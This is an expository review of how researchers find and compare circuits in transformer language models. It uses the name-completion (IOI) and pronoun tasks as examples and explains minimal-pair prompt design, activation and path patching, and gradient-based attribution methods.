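# Shared circuits for related linguistic tasks in transformer language models

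## What it means for two language tasks to share a circuit

Transformer language models are neural networks that predict the next word of a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find which internal parts of such a network are responsible for what it does. Their most detailed results each concern one small task. They pick a kind of sentence that a model completes reliably and look for the few parts that matter to the completion. Studying tasks one at a time leaves open how the results relate to each other, and in particular whether a model uses the same parts for two tasks that look alike to a linguist.

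The unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" calls for a name, "Mary", and "Maria said that" calls for a pronoun, "she". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the first task, called indirect object identification (IOI), as a test for language models in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested five models on both tasks and eight others in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* The name and pronoun tasks both require the model to produce a word that fits a person mentioned earlier in the sentence, so one mechanism could in principle perform both.

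It is debatable how similar the two tasks are. *Beyond Components* (2025) describes IOI as a test of whether a model can work out which names refer to the same person, which would make it closely related to pronoun completion. Hanna and colleagues classify the pronoun task as syntax and IOI as "situation modeling", or keeping track of who has what, because a person who already has a drink cannot give it to himself. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues propose for IOI doesn't require working out who the names refer to or who has what. It collects the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. So a linguist's sense that two tasks belong together is only a reason to compare them.

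### The linguistic terms

Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same person or thing, and the earlier expression is the antecedent of the later one. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) gives the example "John and Mary came to the shop. They bought some milk", where "John and Mary" is the antecedent of "they". In the IOI sentence, the two occurrences of "John" corefer, and the right answer is the other person named.

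In "John gave a drink to Mary", John is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Only some verbs allow an indirect object. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, points out that English speakers accept "gave a drink to Mary" and reject "prepared a drink to Mary".

A syntactic dependency is a grammatical relation between two words, such as a verb and its subject. Other words can come between them. For example, in "The keys on the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun "cabinet".

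Information structure is how a sentence conveys what it is about (the topic), what is in focus and what is presented as already known. "John gave Mary a drink" and "It was Mary that John gave a drink to" report the same event, but the second puts Mary in focus and presents it as already known that John gave somebody a drink.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises these vectors layer by layer. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Layers revise it by addition, so that, for a layer with input x:

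new x = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP block)

An attention head moves information from one token position to another. At the current position it computes a query vector q, and at the current and every earlier position i a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position:

weightᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d), output = (Σᵢ weightᵢ vᵢ) W

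Here d is the number of entries in the query vector, softmax turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one, and W is a fixed matrix that converts the result into a vector the head can add to the stream. Researchers can therefore study where a head attends separately from what it writes. Both depend on what earlier layers have put into the stream, so a head can behave differently in different sentences even though its weights are fixed. Researchers usually refer to a head by its layer and number, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

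An MLP block transforms the information already at each token position but cannot bring in any from elsewhere in the sentence. For example, it can add to the vector for "Maria" the information that this is usually a woman's name. Attention heads and MLP blocks are the model's components. GPT-2 small, the model in which Wang and colleagues studied IOI, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer, and most circuit experiments use it or a similar measure. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 IOI sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability averaged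 only 49%, because many words besides the two names can follow "gave a drink to".

### What counts as a circuit

Every component adds its output to a stream that all later components read, so researchers can draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can enter another's input. A circuit is a small subgraph that causes most of a given behaviour. Researchers find circuits by intervening on the model, for instance by replacing a component's output with its output on a different prompt and checking whether the model's answer changes.

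According to Hanna and colleagues, disabling a circuit should destroy the model's performance on the task, while disabling everything else should leave that performance nearly intact. They say a circuit typically makes up no more than 5% of the model. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 attention heads.

A single task can have more than one such subgraph. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for two subgraphs that could each perform IOI with all other connections set to zero, with a penalty for reusing connections. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common (4.1% of their union), and each produced the right name every time. Because the search was designed to keep the two apart, the result shows that such pairs exist, but not how much the circuits found by ordinary searches would overlap. Finding different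 circuits for two tasks is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the tasks differently, since even two circuits for the same task can be almost disjoint.

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different behaviour, models' reuse of material from the prompt. Searches on different tasks found different sets of attention heads, but the sets repeatedly had some heads in common, and the effect of these common heads carried over from one family of tasks to another. On that evidence, requiring identical sets of heads is too strict a standard for saying that two tasks share a circuit.

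### Three meanings of "shared"

The claim that the name task and the pronoun task share a circuit could mean three things. The same components could appear in both circuits. The components could do the same job in both circuits, even if they are different components. Or the same direction in the residual stream could carry the information that decides the answer in both tasks. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers of the vector, and a vector can lie more or less far along it, as a town can lie more or less far north. A small imaginary model is enough to show how the three claims differ.

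**Same components.** Suppose one attention head belongs to both circuits. In the name sentence, it attends from the second "John" to the first and marks the name as a repeat. In the pronoun sentence, it attends from "that" to "Maria" and carries the name's gender to that position. The head would count as a shared component even though it writes different information in each sentence.

Something like this happens in real models. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, wrote prompts that list which of three links between points A, B and C are present, then give an instruction to check one particular link. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they kept the written instruction but added a vector to the residual stream at an early layer. This vector was the average difference between the model's internal states under one instruction and under the other.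 Both models then checked the link that the written instruction had not mentioned, and the heads that had responded to the fact about one link now responded to the fact about the other. These tasks are artificial and much more alike than IOI and pronoun completion are, but the result shows that a list of heads doesn't determine the heads' roles.

Two circuits can do the same job with different heads. For example, one head might attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy her name forward, while a different head attends from the last word to "Maria" and copies her gender forward. The circuits have no head in common, but both attend to the relevant person and copy the information needed to complete the sentence.

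Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found circuits that used a partly common method despite having few components in common. They gave models that accept both text and images the same five tasks in two forms, such as counting the bananas in a written list or in a picture. On average, the circuits for the two forms had only 18% of their components in common. When the researchers swapped parts between the circuits, the components that handle the question and those that produce the answer could replace their counterparts with little loss in performance, but those that process the list or picture could not.

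Text tasks also show a gap between how much two circuits overlap and how well each performs the other's task. Hanna and colleagues report that circuits for grammatical tasks overlap little, even with one another, but that a circuit for one grammatical task performs other grammatical tasks better than it performs reasoning or factual recall tasks.

Two different models have no components in common, so of the three claims, only the claim that components do the same job can be made across models. For example, Dang and colleagues traced pronoun completion mainly in Qwen3-1.7B and likened the heads that select a pronoun's antecedents to the heads that copy the name in IOI, which Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small. Dang and colleagues are unsure whether their circuit serves only coreference.

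Finally, two tasks can share a direction in the residual stream even when different components write to it in different ways. For example, if one direction represents gender, an MLP block in the pronoun sentence might look up "Maria" and write "female" along it. In the name sentence, an attention head might copy "Mary" forward, and because the name implies a gender, the copy would add to the same direction. Reversing the direction would push "she" towards "he" and "Mary" towards "John". But if the name sentence mentioned Mary and Anna instead, reversing the direction would no longer separate the two names, and the apparent sharing would disappear. Whether the tasks appear to share a direction therefore depends heavily on which prompts the researcher compares.

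The vector that Mohapatra and Bassett added shows that a direction can control which task a model performs. Researchers can separately test whether one direction decides the answer in two different constructions by finding a direction in one and replacing its value in the other. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find such directions.

The image experiments give indirect evidence on this. Nikankin and colleagues observed that the vectors for an image resemble those for the matching text only in later layers. When they copied the late vectors back into earlier layers, the accuracy gap between images and text shrank by about a third on average. Different components had produced a similar format, and making it available earlier improved the answers. However, similarity between whole vectors is weaker evidence than a single direction that works in both settings.

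*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which compares verb agreement across languages, tests these claims separately. It first shows that many of the same heads matter in different languages, then examines where those heads attend to see whether they route information in the same way.

### Why reuse matters

Tracing the IOI circuit required a detailed study of 26 heads, for one sentence pattern in one small model. If every task had its own circuit, researchers would have to repeat that work for every task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, call this "the most pessimistic case" and conclude that a full collection of such circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. But when they compared IOI with a task about the colour of an object, they found that most of the important heads were the same.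 They also used what was known about how these heads interact in IOI to predict correctly what would happen when they altered some of them in the colour task. When tasks share components, researchers can therefore use work on one task to make predictions about another.

Sharing also makes a model harder to edit. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that correcting a stored fact by changing particular weight matrices may disturb other behaviours that rely on the same matrices. The risk depends on which of the three claims holds. If two tasks use the same head but different directions, an edit confined to one direction might spare the other task. If they also share the direction, the edit will probably affect both tasks. Li and Subramani note that their concern applies less directly to interventions on directions than to interventions on whole components. They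 also suggest that reuse may help the model, since an operation that works in many contexts may help it handle new ones.

Shared components can also be too general to show that two tasks are related. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components in the circuits of all six tasks they tried, which ranged from addition to IOI. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token. Two linguistic tasks would share these components even if they had nothing linguistic in common, so any claim that related tasks share a circuit needs an unrelated task for comparison.

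## Building prompt pairs that differ in one respect

Many parts of a language model are active on any sentence. To complete the IOI sentence with "Mary", the model has to process English, produce a name rather than a word like "the", favour names already in the text, and choose the person who isn't giving the drink. Only the last step is specific to IOI. A researcher who disabled components one at a time would find that components for all these steps matter, but couldn't tell which component belongs to which step.

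Researchers run the model on two prompts and move component outputs from one run to the other. Components that respond only to what the prompts share, such as being in English, give almost the same output on both, so exchanging their outputs has almost no effect. The choice of prompts therefore determines which part of the model's behavior the circuit explains. For example, comparing two IOI prompts that differ in who gives the drink can reveal how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not why it produces a name at all.

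The logit difference also cancels factors common to both answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, imagine a head that raises the scores of all names equally. The head would make "Mary" more probable but leave the difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged, so it would not count as part of the IOI circuit.

### Rules for a usable pair

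The two prompts should differ in one factor. Dang and colleagues compared "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which favours "them", with the same sentence with "her bike" in place of "her sister", which favours "her". They chose verbs such as "nodded at" that make little sense with a bicycle. In a separate set of pairs, they kept both people and changed "and" to "with", which also makes "them" less likely.

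Changing one word in a prompt can change two factors. In "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes both which name is repeated and whether its first mention comes before or after the other name. Wang and colleagues separated these factors with further prompts. "John and Mary went to the store, John gave" changes only the position of the first mention, while "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave" changes only which name is repeated. Both factors affected the model's answer, and position had the larger effect.

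The prompts should also have the same number of tokens, because researchers swap outputs position by position. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are one token long, so that each position has the same role in both prompts. Whether a name is one token depends on the model. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) rebuilt the IOI prompts for its test model, EuroLLM 1.7B, and left out names that it splits into several tokens.

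Answers should also be single tokens, since the logit difference compares two tokens. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic in five models, but its main experiments scored only the first token of each answer. Some of its tasks, such as spelling something out, need longer answers, so the circuits found for those tasks may explain only how the answer begins.

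A set of IOI prompts needs both orders of the names. If A is the name that occurs once and B the name that occurs twice, "Mary and John … John" has the order ABB and "John and Mary … John" has the order BAB. (Papers often add the answer, giving ABBA and BABA.) With ABB prompts alone, the right answer is always the first name, so a circuit that picks the first name would look like a circuit for IOI. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from ABB prompts that scored 0.87 on that order but only 0.54 on BAB, where a higher score means the circuit reproduces more of the model's behaviour. A circuit from BAB prompts scored 0.93 and 0.94 on the two orders. The gap was much smaller with another search method, so the risk of using only one order depends partly on the method.

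Varying the vocabulary across prompt pairs reduces the risk of finding a circuit that only handles particular words. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates from a list of 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. The correct answers should vary too. If the answer is always "her", a component that makes "her" more likely in every sentence will look like part of a pronoun circuit.

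Finally, the altered prompt should be ordinary text. Some researchers instead add random noise to the vector of a key word. When Zhang and Nanda did this to the second mention of the giver in IOI, the noise disrupted the mechanism itself. The heads that copy the right name split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, whereas on normal prompts they gave the right name 0.58. Replacing the word with another name changed only the mechanism's input, so the heads kept their normal pattern with the two names' roles swapped.

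### Swapping the repeated name or bringing in a third

Researchers can alter an IOI prompt by swapping the repeated name, so that "Mary and John … John gave" becomes "Mary and John … Mary gave". They can also replace the names with three unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob … Carol gave". Wang and colleagues call these three-name prompts ABC.

After a swap, the prompt is still an IOI prompt, but the correct answer is the other name. Both versions contain the same two names and repeat one of them, so comparing them isolates which name is repeated and where it first appears. An ABC prompt keeps the grammar and still calls for a name, but it repeats no name and has no single right answer. Comparing it with an IOI prompt can therefore also reveal components that respond to repetition itself, an effect that cancels out when the two swapped versions are compared.

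The choice of alteration affects which heads researchers find. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the repeated name in GPT-2 small, they detected three of the four heads that turn attention away from that name, but only one of the three main name movers, which copy the right name to the output. When they instead replaced the two names in the opening clause with new ones, almost every variant of their method detected all three name movers. They suggest that the swap traces the right answer's name or its position, while new names reveal where the model processes the names' identities. Researchers who compare two tasks should therefore alter both in the same way. Otherwise the two circuits may differ only because one comparison used a swap and the other used new names.

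Wang and colleagues also used ABC prompts to disable heads, by replacing a head's output with its average over many of these prompts. Averaging removes whatever varies between the prompts but keeps whatever is constant. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts, unlike one over ABC prompts, would still carry the information that a name occurs twice. They averaged within each template so that the grammatical role of each position stayed the same.

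The same number also means different things under the two alterations. A swap changes the logit difference from about +3.5 to about −3.5, so an intervention that only erases all information about the names brings the difference to zero and appears to restore half of the original behaviour. With ABC prompts, the difference between the original names is already close to zero on average, so erasing that information restores nothing. Probability is a poor measure with ABC prompts, however. Zhang and Nanda found that the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, which was too low to reveal heads that lower it, although the logit difference still detected them.

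### One prompt, two scores

The following example is an illustration rather than a published experiment. It uses one pair of prompts for both IOI and pronoun choice:

| Prompt | Name score: "Mary" minus "John" | Pronoun score: "her" minus "him" |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to | should be positive | should be positive |
| Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave a drink to | should be negative | should be negative |

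Swapping the giver changes one word but not the two people, their order, the length of the prompt or the position of the answer. The name score and the pronoun score use the same text, so differences in wording cannot explain any difference between the two circuits.

The swap also lets us cancel out a constant preference for one answer. "Her" can begin a longer phrase, as in "gave a drink to her sister", while "him" cannot, so the model may favour "her" in both prompts. If the giver contributes e to the pronoun score and this preference contributes b, the two scores are b + e and b − e. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2e.

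But using identical prompts makes some of the sharing trivial. Let h be the model's final vector at the last position, just before it computes the scores, and let w be the fixed vector that the model uses to score each word. Then:

name score = h · (w_Mary − w_John)

pronoun score = h · (w_her − w_him)

The same h appears in both lines because the model has processed the text only once. Suppose one head attends from the second "John" to the first and thereby affects h. Disabling it will usually change both scores, so it will appear in both circuits. This shows that both scores depend on the repeated name in this sentence, but not that the model uses this head for pronouns in other sentences. Researchers can learn more from components that affect only one score, or from testing the head on a pronoun sentence with different wording.

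The model can also score the correct pronoun higher without using the other person's gender. After "John gave a drink to", it may score "her" above "him" even without any mention of Mary, because "him" would not normally refer to John. A second pair can test for this with the prompt "Paul and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the giver is unchanged but the correct pronoun is "him". If the model still scores "her" higher, it is relying on the giver's gender rather than the other person's.

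### Minimal pairs for fifteen constructions

Researchers comparing more than two tasks need a common layout for the prompt pairs. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, built one for seven filler-gap constructions and eight constructions with negative polarity items.

In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is understood as the object of "liked" although it comes earlier. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. With "that" instead of "who", the verb still needs an object, such as "her". Negative polarity items are words such as "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context, for instance a negation or a condition. Each row below gives two prompts, which differ in the contrast column:

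| Construction | Opening | Contrast | Continuation | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | The man knows | who / that | the teacher liked | full stop / her |
| Cleft | It was | the man / clear | that the boss scared | full stop / him |
| Topicalization | Actually, | the kid / (nothing) | the guest hated | full stop / them |
| Conditional | The host will sleep | if / while | the guest eats | any / some |
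| Control | (none) | Paris / Rome | is the capital of | France / Italy |

The full layout divides the continuation into further slots, such as article, noun and verb, so the researchers can compare the verb in one construction with the verb in another even when the sentences differ in length. They exclude words that have no counterpart in other constructions from the analysis.

The control on capital cities requires factual knowledge instead of syntax. Kumon and Yanaka made the distance between the city and the answer similar to that between the related words in the other constructions. A component that carries information over that distance in any sentence should therefore appear in the control too. They found that largely the same components were important across the filler-gap constructions, while the control showed a different pattern.

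Kumon and Yanaka drew on a vocabulary of 4,275 words and used several fillers and answer words, although only "any" and "ever" fit all eight negative polarity contexts. For each construction they made 200 training examples and two test sets of 50, then doubled these numbers by using each pair in both directions. One test set uses the training vocabulary, and the other uses entirely different words and its own template. The separate vocabulary matters most for trained methods such as DAS, which can learn a direction that works only for the words in the training examples. Kumon and Yanaka point out that an earlier test of this kind reused some answer words, so it was not a strict test on new material.

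### Pairs for relations between statements

Pairs for discourse relations, such as cause or contrast between two statements, are harder to build because the natural answer is a whole clause. Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, solved this by listing two continuations in the prompt and asking the model to choose. Only the connective changes within a pair. The right choice is "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so", and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but". In this example, the researchers can compare the scores of "he" and "the", the first words of the two clauses.

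Miao and Kan started from texts that linguists had already annotated with discourse relations. For each relation, they chose five connectives that signal a different relation and had GPT-4o-mini write a continuation to fit each connective. The resulting corpus has 27,754 pairs from four annotated collections. One author checked 40 pairs and judged them all valid. The pairs are less tightly matched than IOI prompts, since connectives such as "because" and "for example" differ in length and the two continuations differ in many words. Both prompts list both continuations, which partly makes up for this because the model sees the same options each time.

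### What can mislead a comparison between tasks

Even well-built pairs can mislead researchers who compare circuits across tasks. If two tasks have the same answer words, components that raise or lower those words will appear in both circuits. This is a concern for the filler-gap constructions, most of which contrast a punctuation mark with a pronoun. The control's answers are country names, which could partly explain why its circuit is different. Kumon and Yanaka reduce the problem by varying the words, and one of their constructions uses "is" instead of the punctuation mark.

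A shared template can make different tasks look alike. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) grouped IOI prompts in several languages by the components and signals that the model used. The prompts grouped first by template and only then by language. Conversely, different wording can make one task look like two. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits in models that rate texts, before and after rewording the prompts. Renaming the labels in the prompt lowered the overlap in connections by 10 to 25 percentage points more than rewording the instruction did. In the worst case, the circuits for two versions of one task shared about as few connections as those for two different tasks, although the overlap in components stayed above 45%. Researchers can separate the effects of task and template by writing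 each task in the same two templates. If the task matters more, circuits for one task in different templates should overlap more than circuits for different tasks in one template.

The position of the answer can also make the two tasks appear to share a circuit. In "Maria said that", the relevant person is mentioned first, as is the correct name in ABB prompts. A head that attends to the first person mentioned would help with both tasks without identifying an antecedent or a recipient. Using both name orders for IOI and adding another person before Maria in half the pronoun prompts would reveal such a head.

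A comparison also means little if the model cannot do one of the tasks. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of the prompts used by Wang and colleagues, but *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports only 57% for the same model and concludes that it does not solve IOI. The prompts or the scoring must differ, so researchers need to check performance on the exact prompts they use. One remedy is to train the model on the task. *Discursive Circuits* reports that GPT-2 medium chose the right continuation in 46% of original prompts and 58% of altered ones after learning the format, and in 80% of both after further training on the task itself. The circuits therefore describe the trained model and may not exist in the original one.

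Researchers must also decide what to do with prompts that the model gets wrong. Dang and colleagues kept only the plural prompts for which the model predicted a plural pronoun, so their circuit describes successful cases. Miao and Kan kept the failures, so their circuits also reflect the model's errors. If researchers keep only successes for one task but include failures for the other, the two circuits may differ for that reason alone.

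## Finding a circuit with activation patching and path patching

In activation patching, researchers swap component outputs between two prompts. The clean prompt is the one whose answer they want to explain, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it.

### Patching one component at a time

For the IOI sentence and a swap of the repeated name, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", and store every component's output at every position.
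2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, "Mary and John … Mary gave a drink to", and record the logit difference, still counted as "Mary" minus "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with its stored output from the clean run. All later components then work with the replacement.
4. Record the new logit difference and repeat for the next component.

To compare results across prompts, researchers usually convert the change into a fraction of the gap between the two original runs:

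normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −3.0 on the corrupted one, and patching one head raises the corrupted value to −1.2. The effect is (−1.2 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.3. The patch moves the logit difference 30% of the way back to its clean value, but the model still prefers "John". An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, 1 means it restored the clean value, and a negative effect means it pushed the model further from the right answer. The effects of all heads need not add up to 1, because one head's contribution can depend on another's.

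Zhang and Nanda patched each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small in this way, averaging over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Every head they detected after swapping the repeated name belonged to the circuit of Wang and colleagues. But they missed many of that circuit's heads, including both of the main heads that attend from the second "John" to the first. They concluded that finding the full circuit required path patching and a good deal of inspection by hand.

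Researchers can also patch larger or smaller units. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position, which shows roughly where the information is. The next step is to patch heads and MLP blocks, and the last is to patch the connections between components.

### Restoring a corrupted run or damaging a clean one

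The procedure above, which Heimersheim and Nanda call "denoising", restores a corrupted run. Researchers can also do the reverse, which the two call "noising", by copying a component's output from the corrupted run into the clean one to see whether the model still gives the right answer. Denoising tests whether a component's clean output is sufficient to bring back the right answer, and noising tests whether that output is necessary for it.

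A component can be necessary without being sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later MLP block raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Damaging the head, the neuron or the vector for either word breaks the completion, so all of them are necessary. Restoring the head alone does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron alone does, because its stored output from the clean run already reflects what the earlier parts did.

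The opposite happens when two heads can each do the same job. Damaging one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring either one is enough to recover the behavior. Restoring therefore finds redundant components that damaging can miss, but it can miss components that must work together, which damaging finds. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) makes the same argument formally and proposes combining the circuits from both procedures.

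Sufficiency here is also relative to the prompt pair, since a patch only has to supply what differs between the two prompts.

The direction of patching makes no difference for some prompt pairs. When two names are swapped, both versions are IOI prompts, so a patch that restores "Mary" in one also damages "John" in the other. If researchers use every pair in both directions, the average restoring and damaging effects are equal. Direction does matter for alterations such as ABC prompts, which have no right answer of their own.

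### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of the patched component. If patching head A changes the answer, A may write to the output directly, or it may change where a later head B attends, and B may then write the answer. Path patching separates these cases by passing the change in one component, the sender, only to a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream, from which the model computes its scores, or the query, key or value of a later head. Choosing among the query, key and value lets researchers separate the sender's effect on where the later head attends from its effect on what that head copies.

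Wang and colleagues carry out path patching in four forward passes, meaning four runs of the model:

1. Run the IOI prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run the matching ABC prompt and store the output of every head.
3. Run the IOI prompt again with the sender's output taken from the ABC run. Hold every other head at its stored IOI output, let the MLP blocks recompute, and save the value that the receiver takes.
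4. Run the IOI prompt once more with the receiver set to the saved value. Let everything after it recompute normally, and measure the logit difference.

The third pass holds the other heads fixed, so the sender's change cannot reach the receiver through them. It can still pass through MLP blocks, so a "direct" effect here means one that passes through no other attention head. Because the procedure disrupts a clean run, a large drop in the logit difference indicates an important path. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 prompt pairs.

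Wang and colleagues used this method to trace the IOI circuit backwards. They began with the final residual stream as the receiver and found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, contributed most to the right answer. They then investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, the key at that position probably contains little about the task, so they took the name movers' queries as the receivers. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had large effects. Using the values of those four heads as the receivers, they found heads active at the second "John", and another round led them to heads in layers 2 and 4.

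*The Same But Different* (2024) points out that path patching by itself only identifies important heads. To learn what the heads do, Wang and colleagues examined their attention patterns and tested what they output. This is slow, and the researcher's expectations can influence the result. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) adds that it is unclear whether a head's strong attention to a position reliably reflects a causal connection.

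Other researchers generalised and automated the approach. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turned it into a formalism for claims about where in a model a behaviour arises. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced an algorithm that starts at the output, patches each incoming connection, keeps those that matter and repeats the process at the components those connections come from.

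### A fast approximation: EAP-IG

Testing every connection takes at least one run per connection. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, even before counting MLP blocks or separating queries, keys and values. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from a few runs by using gradients. A gradient gives the slope of the logit difference with respect to each number in a component's input, or how much the logit difference would change if that number changed slightly. For a connection from component u to component v, the estimate is:

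EAP score = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient at v's input on the clean prompt)

This assumes that the logit difference changes linearly, so the total change equals the step size times the slope at the start. A large negative score means that corrupting the connection should lower the right answer's logit relative to the wrong answer's.

The estimate fails where the curve is flat at the starting point. A small change may then have no effect even though the full change from one prompt to the other would have a large one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to deal with this. It measures the gradient at several points on the straight line between the two inputs and takes the average:

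EAP-IG score = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (average gradient at v's input over m blended inputs)

At the position where the prompts differ, a blended input is a mixture of the vectors for "John" and "Mary". As an invented example, suppose u's output is a single number that changes by 2, and the gradients at five points, starting from the clean prompt, are 0, −0.1, −0.6, −0.9 and −0.4. EAP uses only the gradient at the clean prompt, which gives a score of 2 × 0 = 0. EAP-IG uses the average gradient, −0.4, which gives 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8, so it detects the connection.

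KL divergence, a common measure, tracks how far the model's full set of next-word probabilities has moved from its original predictions. On the unaltered clean prompt, it is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is always zero and EAP cannot score anything. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because the blended inputs have non-zero gradients.

Once every connection has a score, researchers keep the highest-scoring ones or build the circuit greedily, adding one connection at a time. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that both methods still need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one. The scores are also estimates, and Li and Subramani found that another fast method selected quite different circuits for the same tasks.

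### Sentences of different shape

Many automated methods score each connection by adding up its scores at every position in the sentence. Haklay and colleagues describe two errors this causes. A connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero, so the method discards it. A connection with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

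Both errors affected which connections ranked in the top 1% for IOI in GPT-2 small. Preventing scores from cancelling across positions changed 17.1% of these connections, while repeating the same method on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%. Ranking connections by their strongest position instead of their total over all positions changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for different subsets.

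Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each connection separately at each position, and also scores the links that attention creates between positions. For example, to score the link from "Mary" to the last word through one head, it replaces the head's value vector at "Mary" with the corrupted one, recomputes the head's output at the last word, and multiplies the change by the gradient there. It treats keys and queries the same way.

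Scores for particular positions are hard to average when sentences differ in length. Haklay and colleagues therefore use what they call a schema to divide each sentence into labelled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" is labelled Subject, and so is "Black Plague" in another sentence, although it has more tokens. The method adds up the scores within each pair of spans and averages them over sentences. In two models and three tasks, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better for their size than circuits that ignored position. Schemas generated by a language model worked about as well as schemas designed by people.

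However, the spans must come in a fixed order. "John gave a drink to Mary" and "It was Mary that John gave a drink to" have the same participants, but the recipient comes last in the first sentence and before the giver in the second. A single schema could handle longer names in either sentence but couldn't align the two constructions.

### How patching can mislead

Measuring effects by probability can hide heads that lower the right name's score, both with name swaps and with ABC prompts. Zhang and Nanda missed head 11.10 when they measured probability but found it when they measured the logit difference. Probability also exaggerates effects near a threshold. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, raising a word's logit by 2 can raise its probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on its starting probability.

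The logit difference can also be misleading after a swap, because a patch that only erases information looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust it most, but they advise checking each answer's score separately and comparing several measures.

The results of activation patching can depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. When they added random noise to the subject's vector, the patching effect peaked in a group of early and middle MLP layers. When they replaced the subject with another landmark, the peak was two to five times smaller. In IOI, they restored the clean values of the heads that direct the name movers' attention. This recovered the full logit difference after a name swap (a normalised effect of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

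Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the right name, and the heads that normally lower its score did so less strongly. They added eight of the heads that had begun copying to the circuit as backup name movers. They suggest that the model learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, but they didn't test this. Compensation is usually less complete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which it made up about 70% of the lost contribution, so the effect was still visible.

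Path patching can detect the name movers despite the backups because it holds all the other heads fixed while it measures a head's direct effect on the output. Disabling a head without fixing the others lets the backups compensate. If a head has a backup in one task but not in another, disabling it may make it look important only in the task without the backup, even if the model uses it in both.

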